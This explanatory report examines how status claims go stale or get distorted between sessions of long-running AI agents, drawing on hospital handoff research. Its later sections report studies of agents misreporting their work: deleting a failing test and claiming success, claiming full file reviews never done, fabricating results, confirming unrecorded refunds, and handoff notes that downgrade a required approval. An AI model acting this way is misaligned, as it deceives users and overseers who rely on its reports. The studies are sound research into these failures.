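# Stale status claims passed between sessions of long-running AI agents, and what hospital handoffs teach about them

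## What is a stale status claim, and how does it pass between sessions?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop with little human help. It runs a command, reads the result, edits a file and decides what to do next. When a task takes days, the agent works in separate sessions, and each later session starts from text written in an earlier one. Much of that text consists of status claims, which are statements about how things stand, such as "migration finished" or "the supplier can't deliver before March". A status claim is stale if it was true when the agent wrote it and is no longer true.

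Hospitals have had the same problem for much longer. A doctor starting a night shift relies largely on a colleague's notes about the patients, and ward staff admitting a patient inherit a medication list that someone else wrote.

Suppose an agent is building the checkout of an online shop. In session 1 it finishes the payment code, runs the tests, sees them pass and writes "payment tests pass" in its notes. In session 2 it upgrades an outside library for its work on invoices. The payment code also uses this library to round money, as the invoice code does. The payment tests would now fail, but nobody reruns them. In session 3 the agent reads "payment tests pass" and builds refunds on top of the payment code. The refunds come out a cent wrong, and the agent looks for the bug in the new refund code, which is correct.

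Session 1 did its job properly here, and its note was correct when it was written. Stale claims are awkward because the agent that wrote the claim may have made no mistake.

### Why long tasks run in sessions

A language model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (a token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for the model of that name. Even a window this large fills up, because every message, every file the agent opens and the output of every command goes into it. The software engineer Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a 24-hour run won't fit into any window that developers currently plan to build.

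Models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens in the context window grows, an effect engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* traces it partly to the architecture. Each token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairwise relationships. Models have also seen many more short texts than long ones in training. The decline is gradual, but it gives developers a reason to clear the window well before it reaches the hard limit.

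A session is one continuous run of an agent. It ends when the context is full, the task stops or someone restarts the agent. The next session starts with only the text it receives.

A developer can also avoid the restart through compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic has tried both in a system that builds whole applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be its limit, and compaction did not fix this, so the engineers cleared the context window completely and gave a fresh agent a structured handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not stop early, so they dropped the resets and ran it as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Better models still face the inheritance problem, because after a compaction the model has only the summary to go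 by for everything the summary replaced, which makes compaction as much of a boundary for a status claim as a restart.

### How a claim gets across

State crosses these boundaries through four channels. The simplest is progress notes, a file where the agent records what it has done and what remains. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature that lets Claude models keep a folder of files, recommends a progress log that the agent reads at the start of each session and updates at the end.

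Stored memories last longer and are less tied to a single task. They might hold a customer's preferences or a lesson from an earlier project, and an agent may use them in an unrelated task. When the memory tool is on, the model gets a standing instruction to check the memory folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context window "might be reset at any moment". Memories can also change while no agent is working on the task. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, then revises the memories, with or without a human checking the changes first. A session may therefore inherit a claim in words that no earlier session wrote.

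Compaction summaries are the third channel. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a method in which the model writes the summary itself and a developer can keep the last few turns of the conversation word for word. Its coding agent, Claude Code, keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, discards redundant tool output, and continues with the summary plus the five files it opened most recently. OpenAI's compaction instead produces an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" forward and is not intended for humans to read, so developers have no text in which to check any status claims it contains.

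The last channel is reports from other agents. A lead agent sends out sub-agents, each starting with an empty context window. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens in its search, then return a summary that is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. The lead agent saw none of that search, so it receives a claim like "the vendor's software has no export function" much as it would receive a note from last week.

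Each of these channels shortens the text, and evidence is an obvious thing to cut. Anthropic's article on context engineering recommends clearing old tool results as one of the safest and lightest forms of compaction: "why would the agent need to see the raw result again?" This is sensible advice for saving space, but the raw result behind "payment tests pass" is the test output, and clearing it leaves the claim without its evidence.

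### What a status claim consists of

A complete status claim has four parts. Here is the information session 1 had when it wrote its three-word claim, and what session 3 has to guess.

| Part | What session 1 had | What session 3 cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim asserts | Payment tests pass | (this part survived) |
| When the agent observed it | Monday, at version A of the code | Whether anything relevant has changed since |
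| On what evidence | The test command and its output | Whether "tests" meant all of them or a handful, and how to run them again |
| Who observed it | Session 1, which ran the command itself | Whether the writer saw the result or repeated someone else's report |

For software, a version number is more useful than a date for recording when a claim was made. A claim from an hour ago may be worthless if another session has been changing the code since, while a month-old claim about code that nobody has touched is probably fine.

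Adding the "when" also turns "payment tests pass", which can go stale, into "the payment tests passed at version A", which stays true because it is about the past. The new wording is also more useful to session 3, which can compare version A with the current version, see the upgraded library and suspect that the tests may no longer pass.

Engineers use the term "provenance" for the recorded link from a claim to its evidence. Some of it takes almost no effort to keep. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied coding agents that take over half-finished work. In their structured notes, software fills in the changed files and the latest test command from the logs, and the agent leaving the work (the predecessor) adds what it is unsure of. The instructions for the agent taking over (the successor) present the whole note as historical evidence, to check against the code before relying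 on it. Notes are still needed because, as KC and Budathoki point out, a successor with only the files cannot tell what its predecessor tested, what failed or why a file changed.

### Four things that can go wrong

Session 3 can be misled by a status claim in three ways, and the remedies have little in common.

The claim may be false when written. For example, session 1 might run only the card-payment tests, see them pass and write "payment tests pass", though the bank-transfer tests were broken all along. Anthropic's engineers found, in their work on application building, that agents asked to evaluate their own output tend to praise it confidently even when it is plainly mediocre. A separate agent set up as a tester would find real problems and then talk itself into approving the work anyway, until the engineers had tuned its instructions over several rounds. This kind of error has to be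 caught before the note is written, with a proper test and preferably a sceptical second party. Careful transmission would only pass the error on intact. Read-back, in which the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can correct it, would not help either, because session 3 would repeat "payment tests pass" and session 1 would agree.

A claim may also be distorted in copying. For example, the agent in session 1 correctly writes "payment tests pass, with the bank-transfer test switched off", but a compaction trims this to "payment tests pass", which is inaccurate. An agent that has the original wording, or a link to it, can catch the error by comparing the two versions, without running anything.

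Finally, the claim may have been true once but is now out of date. This is a stale claim in the strict sense, and comparing it with its source won't reveal the problem and can seem to confirm the claim. Session 3 could follow the link back to Monday's test output and find every test passing, because every test did pass on Monday. Session 3 needs to check the claim against the current state of the world, in this case by running the tests again at version B.

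*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) defines staleness by comparing a memory with the current record. A memory comes from a source record, which a newer record may later replace as the authority on the same question. The current record is the newer one if it exists and the source otherwise, and the memory is stale when the current record withdraws what the memory states. In the paper's main scenario, a record from day 31 reports that a targeted discount hurt customer retention and forbids using it again. A record from day 68 withdraws the ban. On day 79, the agent makes a decision with a one-line memory of the ban that nobody has updated. The memory still links correctly to the day-31 record, so checking it against that source would not reveal that it is stale. The agent would have to compare it with the day-68 record.

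The payment example is harder in one respect, because it has no $S_1$, that is, no record that the payment tests now fail. The only clue is session 2's note that it upgraded the rounding library. The note doesn't mention payments, so someone has to work out that the upgrade affects the payment tests. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios, tests language models on implicit conflicts like this one. It found that a model can recognise that a memory is out of date and still fail to apply the updated belief.

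Routine cleanup won't remove such claims. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a system for managing stale memories, notes that a stale memory can remain highly relevant to the task, so that a search by relevance keeps retrieving it. Anthropic's memory documentation suggests periodically deleting files that no one has accessed for a long time. That rule would never remove "payment tests pass", because every session opens the file. A stale claim can also lead to new false ones. Once session 3 has relied on the payment note to write "refunds finished", the file contains two bad claims, and the newer one looks up to date.

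Omission is a fault of the whole note rather than of any one sentence. If session 2 had written only "invoices finished" and left out the upgrade, every sentence in the notes would still be something a session had honestly observed, but session 3 would have lost its only hint. An agent can't re-verify a sentence that isn't there. Anthropic's engineers warn that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance "only becomes apparent later". Anyone who writes a note faces the same difficulty, because they have to choose what to keep before knowing what the next session will need. The usual remedy is a form with fixed fields, on the theory that a blank next to "dependencies changed" is easier to notice than a missing sentence, though a form can't catch omissions that nobody thought to include a field for.

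### The hospital counterparts

The closest thing in a hospital to the end of an agent's session is the end of a shift. *Tool: Handoff*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines a handoff as a standardized way of transferring information "along with authority and responsibility" when a patient's care changes hands. The information should cover how uncertain the diagnosis is, how the patient has responded to treatment, what has changed recently, and the plan, including what to do if things go wrong. An older AHRQ primer distinguishes the handoff, which is the transfer of responsibility, from the sign-out, which is the transfer of information. The sign-out usually includes a written sheet with a few lines on each patient. These lines are status claims, and they can go out of date as soon as the doctor has typed them. Information passed between shifts also has faults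 similar to those in information passed between agent sessions. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit*, a review for intensive-care doctors, mentions errors of "omission or corruption of information" at handovers.

Medication reconciliation deals with one kind of status claim, the list of what a patient takes. Patients often start, stop or change medicines when they enter a hospital, move between units or go home. PSNet's *Medication Reconciliation* (2019), a primer on AHRQ's patient-safety site, explains that hospital clinicians may not have the full list from before admission, or may not know of a recent change, and the patient then goes home with a drug missing, doubled or at the wrong dose. Clinicians call accidental differences between lists unintended discrepancies. To reconcile the lists, staff compare the patient's actual medicines with the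 current orders at each transfer of care and resolve the differences. AHRQ tells them to get the list from the patient where possible, otherwise from family, pharmacies or old records, and then to confirm it. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made reconciliation one of its national safety goals in 2005. Asking the patient is the closest a hospital comes to an agent rerunning its tests, because a prescription record shows what someone should be taking, and only the patient (or whoever fills the pill box) can tell staff what they actually take.

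The comparison with agents is fair because a night doctor and a successor agent both become responsible for something that keeps changing, based on a description by someone who has stopped watching it. Patients can get worse after the handoff sheet is printed, and code can change after the note is written. Responsibility can also be unclear. AHRQ reports that confusion over who is in charge, and from exactly when, has been a major contributor to medical errors. In the payment example, it was nobody's job to rerun the tests after the upgrade, because session 2 was doing invoices and the agent in session 3 treated the matter as closed. Osmani quotes Anthropic's similar comparison with a software project run in shifts, in which "each new engineer arrives with no memory of what happened" before. A doctor who comes back in the morning, however, remembers yesterday's patients, and the night doctor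 can usually phone a colleague at home. The agent in session 3 has only the notes, the code and whatever it checks.

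## How often are hospital handoff notes wrong, and how fast do they age?

A doctor covering the wards at night usually carries a printed sign-out sheet and looks at it when a nurse calls. A sheet printed at 6 pm may be correct for every patient at that moment. *Half-life of a printed handoff document* (Rosenbluth, Jacolbia and colleagues, 2015) found that, at one San Francisco hospital, half of the patients on such a sheet would have at least one outdated item by midnight.

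### The half-life of a printed sheet

The researchers studied doctors' orders, not actual handoff sheets. They picked a random day in 2014 and took 100 adult inpatients, leaving out intensive care and the maternity ward. They chose four items that handoff sheets usually include and that a doctor's order can change: medications, diet, location and code status (whether staff should try to resuscitate the patient). They read all 1,563 relevant orders from the 24 hours after 6 pm and noted when each patient's first one came. From that moment, a sheet printed at 6 pm would be potentially wrong about that patient. The half-life is the time it takes for this to happen to half of the patients.

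The half-life of a printed handoff sheet was 6 hours on the night shift and 3.3 hours on the day shift, for a sheet printed at 6 am. Doctors changed at least one order for 59% of patients overnight, 86% during the day and 92% over 24 hours. About 90% of the orders concerned medication.

The term "half-life" suggests radioactive decay, where the same fraction of the remaining atoms decays in each equal period. If handoff sheets aged this way with a half-life of 6 hours, the number of outdated entries on a sheet of 20 patients after $t$ hours would be $20 \times (1 - 2^{-t/6})$. Here is that prediction next to the observed percentages, scaled to 20 patients.

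| Hours after 6 pm | Outdated entries with constant decay | Outdated entries observed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 15 | 12 |
| 24 | 19 | 18 |

The formula overestimates how many entries are out of date at 6 am, but it is about right again by the next evening. Only about 2 of the 10 entries still current at midnight went out of date by morning, whereas constant decay would have made 5 outdated. Orders came much faster after the day shift arrived.

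The second half of the night may be quiet because doctors write fewer orders at 3 am, or because the patients whose treatment changes often have already had their first change by midnight, leaving mostly stable patients. The published percentages allow a rough check. Of the 41 patients with no change overnight, 33 (80%) had one during the day, compared with 53 of the other 59 (90%). If the remaining patients were mostly stable, the gap should be bigger, so the time of day probably matters more, though a hundred patients on a single day are too few to settle it.

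A single half-life is a poor rule for how long to trust a sheet. Six hours would be too long in the morning, and too long for surgical patients, whose sheets had a half-life of 2.2 hours against 6 for everyone else (there were only 44 surgical patients, and the difference was at the edge of statistical significance). Sheets go out of date because people change things. On average, 2.5 different people wrote orders for each patient during the day and 1.4 at night. For the same reason, a version number is more useful than a date on a claim about software.

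Orders changing a patient's code status were more common overnight, although nights were otherwise quiet. At night, a team may have only one or two people in the building and no scheduled rounds at which to tell others about the change.

The half-life treats a patient's entry as outdated after any change, so one adjusted dose among a dozen drugs counts as much as a new instruction not to resuscitate. If ten of 20 entries are outdated, some of those ten may therefore still be useful. The measure also ignores whether the patient has got better or worse, which is often what the night doctor most needs to know. Rosenbluth and colleagues point out that patients at a specialist hospital like theirs may be sicker than average, and sicker patients probably have more changes.

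### Errors that stay on the list

Even a new sign-out sheet can contain errors. In January 2006, researchers at one hospital compared the daily sign-outs of ten interns (doctors in their first year of training) with the medication records in the charts of 165 patients. Even with a day allowed for interns to record changes, 1,876 of 6,942 medication entries (27%) did not match. Four fifths of the mismatches were omissions, meaning drugs in the chart but missing from the sign-out. The rest were commissions, meaning drugs on the sign-out but not in the chart.

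Those 1,876 mismatches came from 758 original errors, so the average error appeared on about two and a half daily lists. About 63% of the original errors were still on the list on a later day.

The interns kept their sign-outs as word-processor files. Each day's version of such a file usually starts as a copy of the previous day's, so a wrong line stays until someone who knows it is wrong happens to read it and removes it. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader can notice a drug that shouldn't be on the list more easily than one that is missing. This may be why 68% of omissions persisted, compared with 53% of commissions.

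The interns were better at catching potentially serious omissions. Fewer than half of these lasted beyond the first day, compared with 70% of other omissions. Commissions showed no such pattern, although the researchers rated 38% of them as potentially severely harmful, compared with only 11% of omissions. A stale claim on a medication list is a commission, because the list still includes a drug that someone has stopped. Errors in the medication history itself can last for the whole stay, and *REAMINAS* (2026) found many of them still present in the discharge letter.

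### Copying in electronic records

Linking the sign-out to the electronic record fixes part of this, because software can then fill in the current medication list. The hospital in San Francisco already had such a link, but its sheets still went out of date because doctors printed them. Most of a medical record is also free text, which no software keeps current, and clinicians write much of it by copying.

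Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured how much of the text in patients' notes is duplicated. They examined every note that staff of the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020, about 104 million notes on nearly two million people. Their program marked text as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all the text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes. The other 46% came from somebody else's, though this may include some standard templates that several authors use.

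Steinkamp and colleagues attribute the copying to the software rather than to laziness. The software requires a new document for every visit or hospital day, so the practical way to keep an important fact in view is to copy it into the latest note. Without copying, the facts are scattered across many notes. Telephone notes, for example, contain little copied text and average 42 new words each, so a reader would need about a dozen of them to find 500 words of new information.

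Copying makes mistakes harder to correct, however. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that errors spread through a record until there are too many copies to fix, and that the record software has no way to mark a statement as wrong. Their program could not tell whether any of the copied text was false, and it would count a childhood allergy correctly listed in 200 notes as duplication.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked copied text for errors in an intensive care unit where residents (doctors in training) write most of the notes. The unit's record system logs whether each character was typed, copied or filled in by a template. By 2022, residents were typing only 9% of the text in their notes and copying 56%. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 of the 2022 notes with orders, test results and medication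 records from the 24 hours before the author finished the note. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

Most of these were omissions. Only 58 were what Grattan and colleagues call temporal errors, statements that were no longer true by the time the note was finished. One note said that a patient's oxygen measurement had improved "today" and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. That sentence was carried over from an earlier day, and since then the measurement had fallen again and the team had restarted the drug.

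The true number of stale claims was probably higher than 58. Grattan and colleagues list "No new imaging" as an example of an error of commission. The note's author had copied it from two days earlier, and the patient had since had two X-rays. If the sentence was correct when first written, it was a stale claim.

Temporal errors were also the only type linked to copying. They were more common in notes with more copied text and in notes for patients who had been in hospital longer, though both correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.15). This pattern would fit old sentences going out of date. The study had only one reviewer, and because that reviewer looked for errors only in the copied passages, the results don't show whether typed text was any more accurate.

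An error can stay in the record even after a reader notices it. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) spent about 100 hours watching surgical teams use their record system and interviewed 15 of the clinicians. In one case, a resident had correctly recorded in the plan that a patient's feeding tube was out, but the same note also contained text from the day before, in which the tube was still in. The resident explained that checking and editing this every time was tedious. A senior surgeon described reading that a wound had been "closed with staples", knowing that it had not been, and neither correcting the note nor telling its author.

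Lee and colleagues found that other surgeons in the group read closely and fixed mistakes, but became less careful on busy shifts. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025) also said they forget to update copied text, especially when busy. The volume of text makes careful reading harder. Steinkamp and colleagues estimate that a doctor seeing ten typical patients in a day would have about 85 single-spaced pages to review, half of it repetition. A nurse practitioner told Lee and colleagues that nobody was going to read the full note anyway, so what mattered was how one presented the patient on rounds.

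### Receivers rarely ask

In a spoken sign-out, the incoming doctor can question what is on the sheet. In spring 2006, researchers recorded 503 patient sign-outs by eight teams at a teaching hospital. The median time per patient was 35 seconds, and in 59% of the sign-outs the receiver asked no questions. Across all 503, receivers repeated information back 46 times and disagreed nine times. Only half of the spoken sign-outs described the patient's current condition. Several participants said the recorder had made them more thorough than usual, so ordinary sign-outs may well have been worse.

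Doctors who worked only the night asked about half as many questions per patient as colleagues from the patient's own team. Many covering doctors felt they were just minding the patients until morning and tended to accept the day team's plans. That is risky when the day team is wrong, because the night doctor is the first person to look at the case afresh.

Distortion could also be measured at this hospital because its rota had patients signed out twice. Day teams signed out to an on-call intern, who signed the same patients out to the night doctor a few hours later. The intern often barely knew these patients and had to repeat what someone else had said quickly that afternoon. In 46 of 211 second sign-outs (22%), important information from the first was missing or wrong. If each further retelling introduced errors or omissions at the same rate, fewer than half of the accounts would be intact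 after three retellings, though the recordings cover only one.

The night doctors had not heard the first version, so they rarely noticed these errors unless the patient came to harm.

### When errors reach patients

In one recorded handoff, the outgoing doctor said the covering doctor should feel free to treat a heavy drinker's anxiety as alcohol withdrawal if it started to look like that, but nobody was told to check. The written sheet mentioned a panic attack and left out the drinking. The patient went untreated for several hours and then deteriorated sharply. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care*, omissions in such recordings may have contributed to delayed diagnosis and treatment, near misses and duplicated work.

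In earlier interviews at the University of Chicago in 2004, 26 interns described what had gone wrong after handoffs. They reported 25 incidents from the preceding shifts, and in 21 of them the gap in the handoff left a doctor unsure what to do. Some doctors checked the chart or the patient, which took time and sometimes meant repeating tests. One covering intern took more than six calls about a patient whose blood pressure was often over 200. The day intern had never mentioned the high blood pressure, and in an interview the day after that shift complained of not having been told about it or the drugs it needed.

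The researchers also asked for the worst event that a poor sign-out had caused in the past year. In five of the 21 answers, staff had resuscitated a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order, because the written sign-out omitted the code status.

These are serious cases, but we can't estimate how common such events are from interviews about them. The best evidence on the other side is *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (2026), a study of 21,136 patients. It found no significant link between a handoff in the emergency department and death in hospital, admission to intensive care or length of stay. When it identified handoffs by shift-change times, the risk of death was 1.05 times as high with a handoff as without (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.20).

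So handoffs in emergency departments probably don't cause many deaths, although the interval includes a rise of up to 20%. The comparison covers patients with and without a handoff, and doesn't separate good handoffs from bad ones. Most wrong entries may also do no harm, because staff catch them or never act on them.

### When the chart is wrong too

The figures for interns' medication lists and for copied text depend on the chart, including its orders and results, being correct, which it sometimes isn't. *Lost in transcription* (2025) compared the case notes from surgical ward rounds with what the doctors had discussed. Nearly a third of the major points, those that could seriously affect care if nobody recorded them, were missing from the notes. For 11% of patients, the notes contained at least one wrong plan. Comparing a handoff sheet with the notes would not reveal these errors and omissions,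 because the notes were wrong or incomplete from the start.

An error in the chart can make the measured error rate for handoff sheets too high or too low. If the sheet is right and the chart is wrong, the researchers count a correct entry as an error. If a clinician copied the mistake from the chart into the sheet, the two match, so the researchers count a wrong entry as correct. The second case may be common, given how much text clinicians copy.

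In *Hidden health IT hazards*, Orenstein, Ferro and colleagues (2019) compared two documents for each of 50 children moving from intensive care to an ordinary ward, without treating either document as the standard. The documents were the official transfer note and the handoff document, which followed the structured I-PASS format, both from around the time of the transfer. The researchers counted a difference only if a doctor who had read just one of the two could plausibly make a decision that severely harmed the child. They found 34 such differences, in 14 of the 50 transfers. In one pair, one document had an instruction to hold two drugs and the other had an instruction to continue them. In another, one document recorded too little sodium in the blood and the other too much.

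In 20 of the 34 differences, the official note lacked something that the handoff document contained, while the reverse was true in only 4. A study that took the official note as its standard would have counted many of these as errors in the handoff document. The 12 handoff documents, out of 50, that ran to more than 2,500 characters accounted for 27 of the 34 differences. Length partly reflects how complicated a patient is, but the link between length and differences remained after Orenstein and colleagues adjusted for the number of medicines and the length of stay, though with a very wide margin of error.

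Even with both documents side by side, it was hard to judge which differences were dangerous. One of the two doctors who compared the documents initially found 21 and the other found 46, and only 14 were the same.

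## How do false or distorted claims get into agents' notes?

False claims are easier to study in agents than in hospitals, because agents' software logs every command they run and every result they get. Researchers can check an agent's report against the log to see whether the reported work took place. A hospital researcher has to compare one document with another, and either may be wrong.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports, each from a different real coding session, against the session logs. They found that 162 reports (37%) had at least one claim that the log contradicted or that went beyond what the log supported, and 57 had three or more. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it. The agents wrote these reports for developers, but a later session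 often has little else to rely on.

### Claims that are false when written

Some false claims are blatant. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to convert a project's integration tests to a new setting. When one test kept failing, the agent deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, but in its summary for the user it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick beside it. A successor reading that line would think the tests covered more than they did.

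More often the agent has done something real and then claims too much for it. To see what false claims look like, Yang and colleagues sorted 339 that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work achieved. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, watched it start in 19 milliseconds and wrote that it "should start normally". The user tried it and it hung. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Passing tests are therefore weak evidence that the sentence next to them is true. (The sample leaves out false claims that no user noticed, so the mix may be different among those.)

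*OverclaimBench* tests agents' claims about which files they have reviewed, under controlled conditions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The files fitted into each model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. A file counted as opened if the agent received even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). The agent admitted the gap in only 20% of those 774 runs, did not mention it in 28%, and claimed to have reviewed everything in 53%.

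The models differed in how they misled the reader. These five show the range.

| Model | Runs with a file left unread | Of those: admitted it | Kept quiet | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |

A successor that has the log can at least use it to check a claim of full review, but Grok usually leaves no claim to check.

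The false claims also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Runs that said their review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but anyone reading those reports would know the review was unfinished.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the reviews large and tedious, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and tuned the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, but the more capable models in the test were no more honest about unfinished reviews than the weaker ones from the same company.

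Using sub-agents did not fix the problem either. When Smyth and colleagues required the lead agent to delegate, more runs covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete (depending on the model) did not disclose it. They quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in the system card published with Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

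Agents misreport other kinds of work too. In MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of agents that do machine-learning research, about 80% of the cases the researchers inspected contained fabricated or invalid experimental results, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026).

### Why agents report success they did not achieve

The most likely cause is training. If the scoring process checks only a model's summary of its attempt, it rewards convincing summaries. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by o3, one of its 2025 models, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

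Smyth and colleagues offer another possibility. If training tasks are short enough that the model always does what it reports, training doesn't distinguish doing the work from reporting it as done. The difference appears only later, on a job so tedious that finishing it takes far more work than claiming to have finished. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right. Under either one, we would expect the most false reports on the long jobs that need handoff notes.

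Training seems to have helped with some forms of misreporting. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a digital agency's reading of Anthropic's system card, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 also claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete runs, so an improvement on one test may not carry over to other kinds of report.

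How often agents make false claims also depends on the setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted how often agents that had failed a simulated customer-service task told the customer it was done. Typically, an airline agent might confirm a refund that the database has no record of. Agents made such false claims in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. Advani takes this as a hint that independent checking suppresses false reports, but only one domain allowed such checks, so something else about telecom tasks could be responsible. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-5.2, so the contrast between the domains is more informative than the rates.

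A second model reading the transcript was a weak safeguard in those tests. The best judge Advani tried scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because confident closing language persuaded the judges. Newer models do better. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the log and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. With a procedure built around their categories of false claim, it found 87%, and about one in eleven of the claims it flagged was not false. If the log still exists, a model can therefore detect most false claims in a report before anyone copies them into a note.

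### Losing track of who said it

A claim can also go wrong when an agent condenses a long history into a short memory. In the payment example, the three-word note left out who had observed the result, among other details. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark that measures this kind of loss.

Zhan and colleagues made pairs of histories from 50 customer-service conversations. In one version, the user states something, such as living in Seattle. In the other, the same statement comes from another source, such as a third-party report, and the user never confirms it. The rest of the conversation is the same. They did this for seven kinds of mix-up, which gave 350 pairs. For example, an assistant's suggestion might be stored as the user's decision, or an outside procedure as a standing rule.

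A model then consolidates each history by extracting a limited number of short memories to keep. "The user lives in Seattle" is an acceptable memory of the first version. As a memory of the second, it is misleading even if the user does live in Seattle, because it reads as something the user said. Zhan and colleagues call such a memory "washed". A source-attributed memory would record that the statement came from a third-party report.

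They tested seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the statements that the user had not endorsed, kept 8.2% with the source intact, and recorded 17.8% in a form that gave the statement more authority than its source had. So when a model recorded an unendorsed statement, it lost the source about two times in three. Sources were lost in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and the remaining combination recorded none of these statements.

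Leaving statements out reduces the risk of distorting them, but the same models dropped 38.5% of the statements that the user really had made. When Zhan and colleagues marked statements as required in the memory, far fewer went missing, but the share with inflated authority rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement cut that share to 9.9%.

To test how a washed memory affects later decisions, they gave agents a ready-made memory and a task that depended on it, such as updating the user's profile. Both versions of a pair involved the same tool call, but only the user's own statement permitted it.

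| What the agent received | Acted without permission | Acted with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Washed memory | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Washed memory with a general warning that memories may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Source-attributed memory | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Washed memory with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source-attributed memory with a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

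With washed memories, the agents acted about equally often in both cases, since nothing in the text distinguished them. The general warning made them act less often in both. Putting the source back into the sentence helped only a little, and agents still took 40.5% of the forbidden actions. A separate label stating whether the user had authorised the claim was effective.

Those labels were correct because the researchers supplied them. In a further test, a model identified the message each memory came from, and software derived the label from who had sent that message. The complete system took a forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases without labels and in none with the automatic labels, and it completed as many permitted tasks either way. Zhan and colleagues ran this test on one combination of models, which they had chosen because it did well in earlier rounds.

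The labels would need to change for status claims. AuthMem-Bench ranks the user's word highest and treats tool output as unendorsed, which makes sense when the question is what the user wants. For a claim like "payment tests pass", tool output is the best evidence, and an agent's own statement is weaker evidence. Zhan and colleagues present their ranking as a policy that each deployment can set, so a coding system could instead label a claim "from the test log" or "repeated from an earlier note".

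### Turning a requirement into a remark

A note can keep a fact but distort what the reader should do about it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has given that approval. A reviewing agent spots this. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

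Each of Sun and colleagues' 1,296 trials had three steps. A reviewer with all the information identified the restriction, a model wrote a handoff note, and an executor chose an action after seeing the note but not the full policy. They used only trials in which the reviewer identified the restriction correctly, and the restriction never changed, so any weakening happened in the note.

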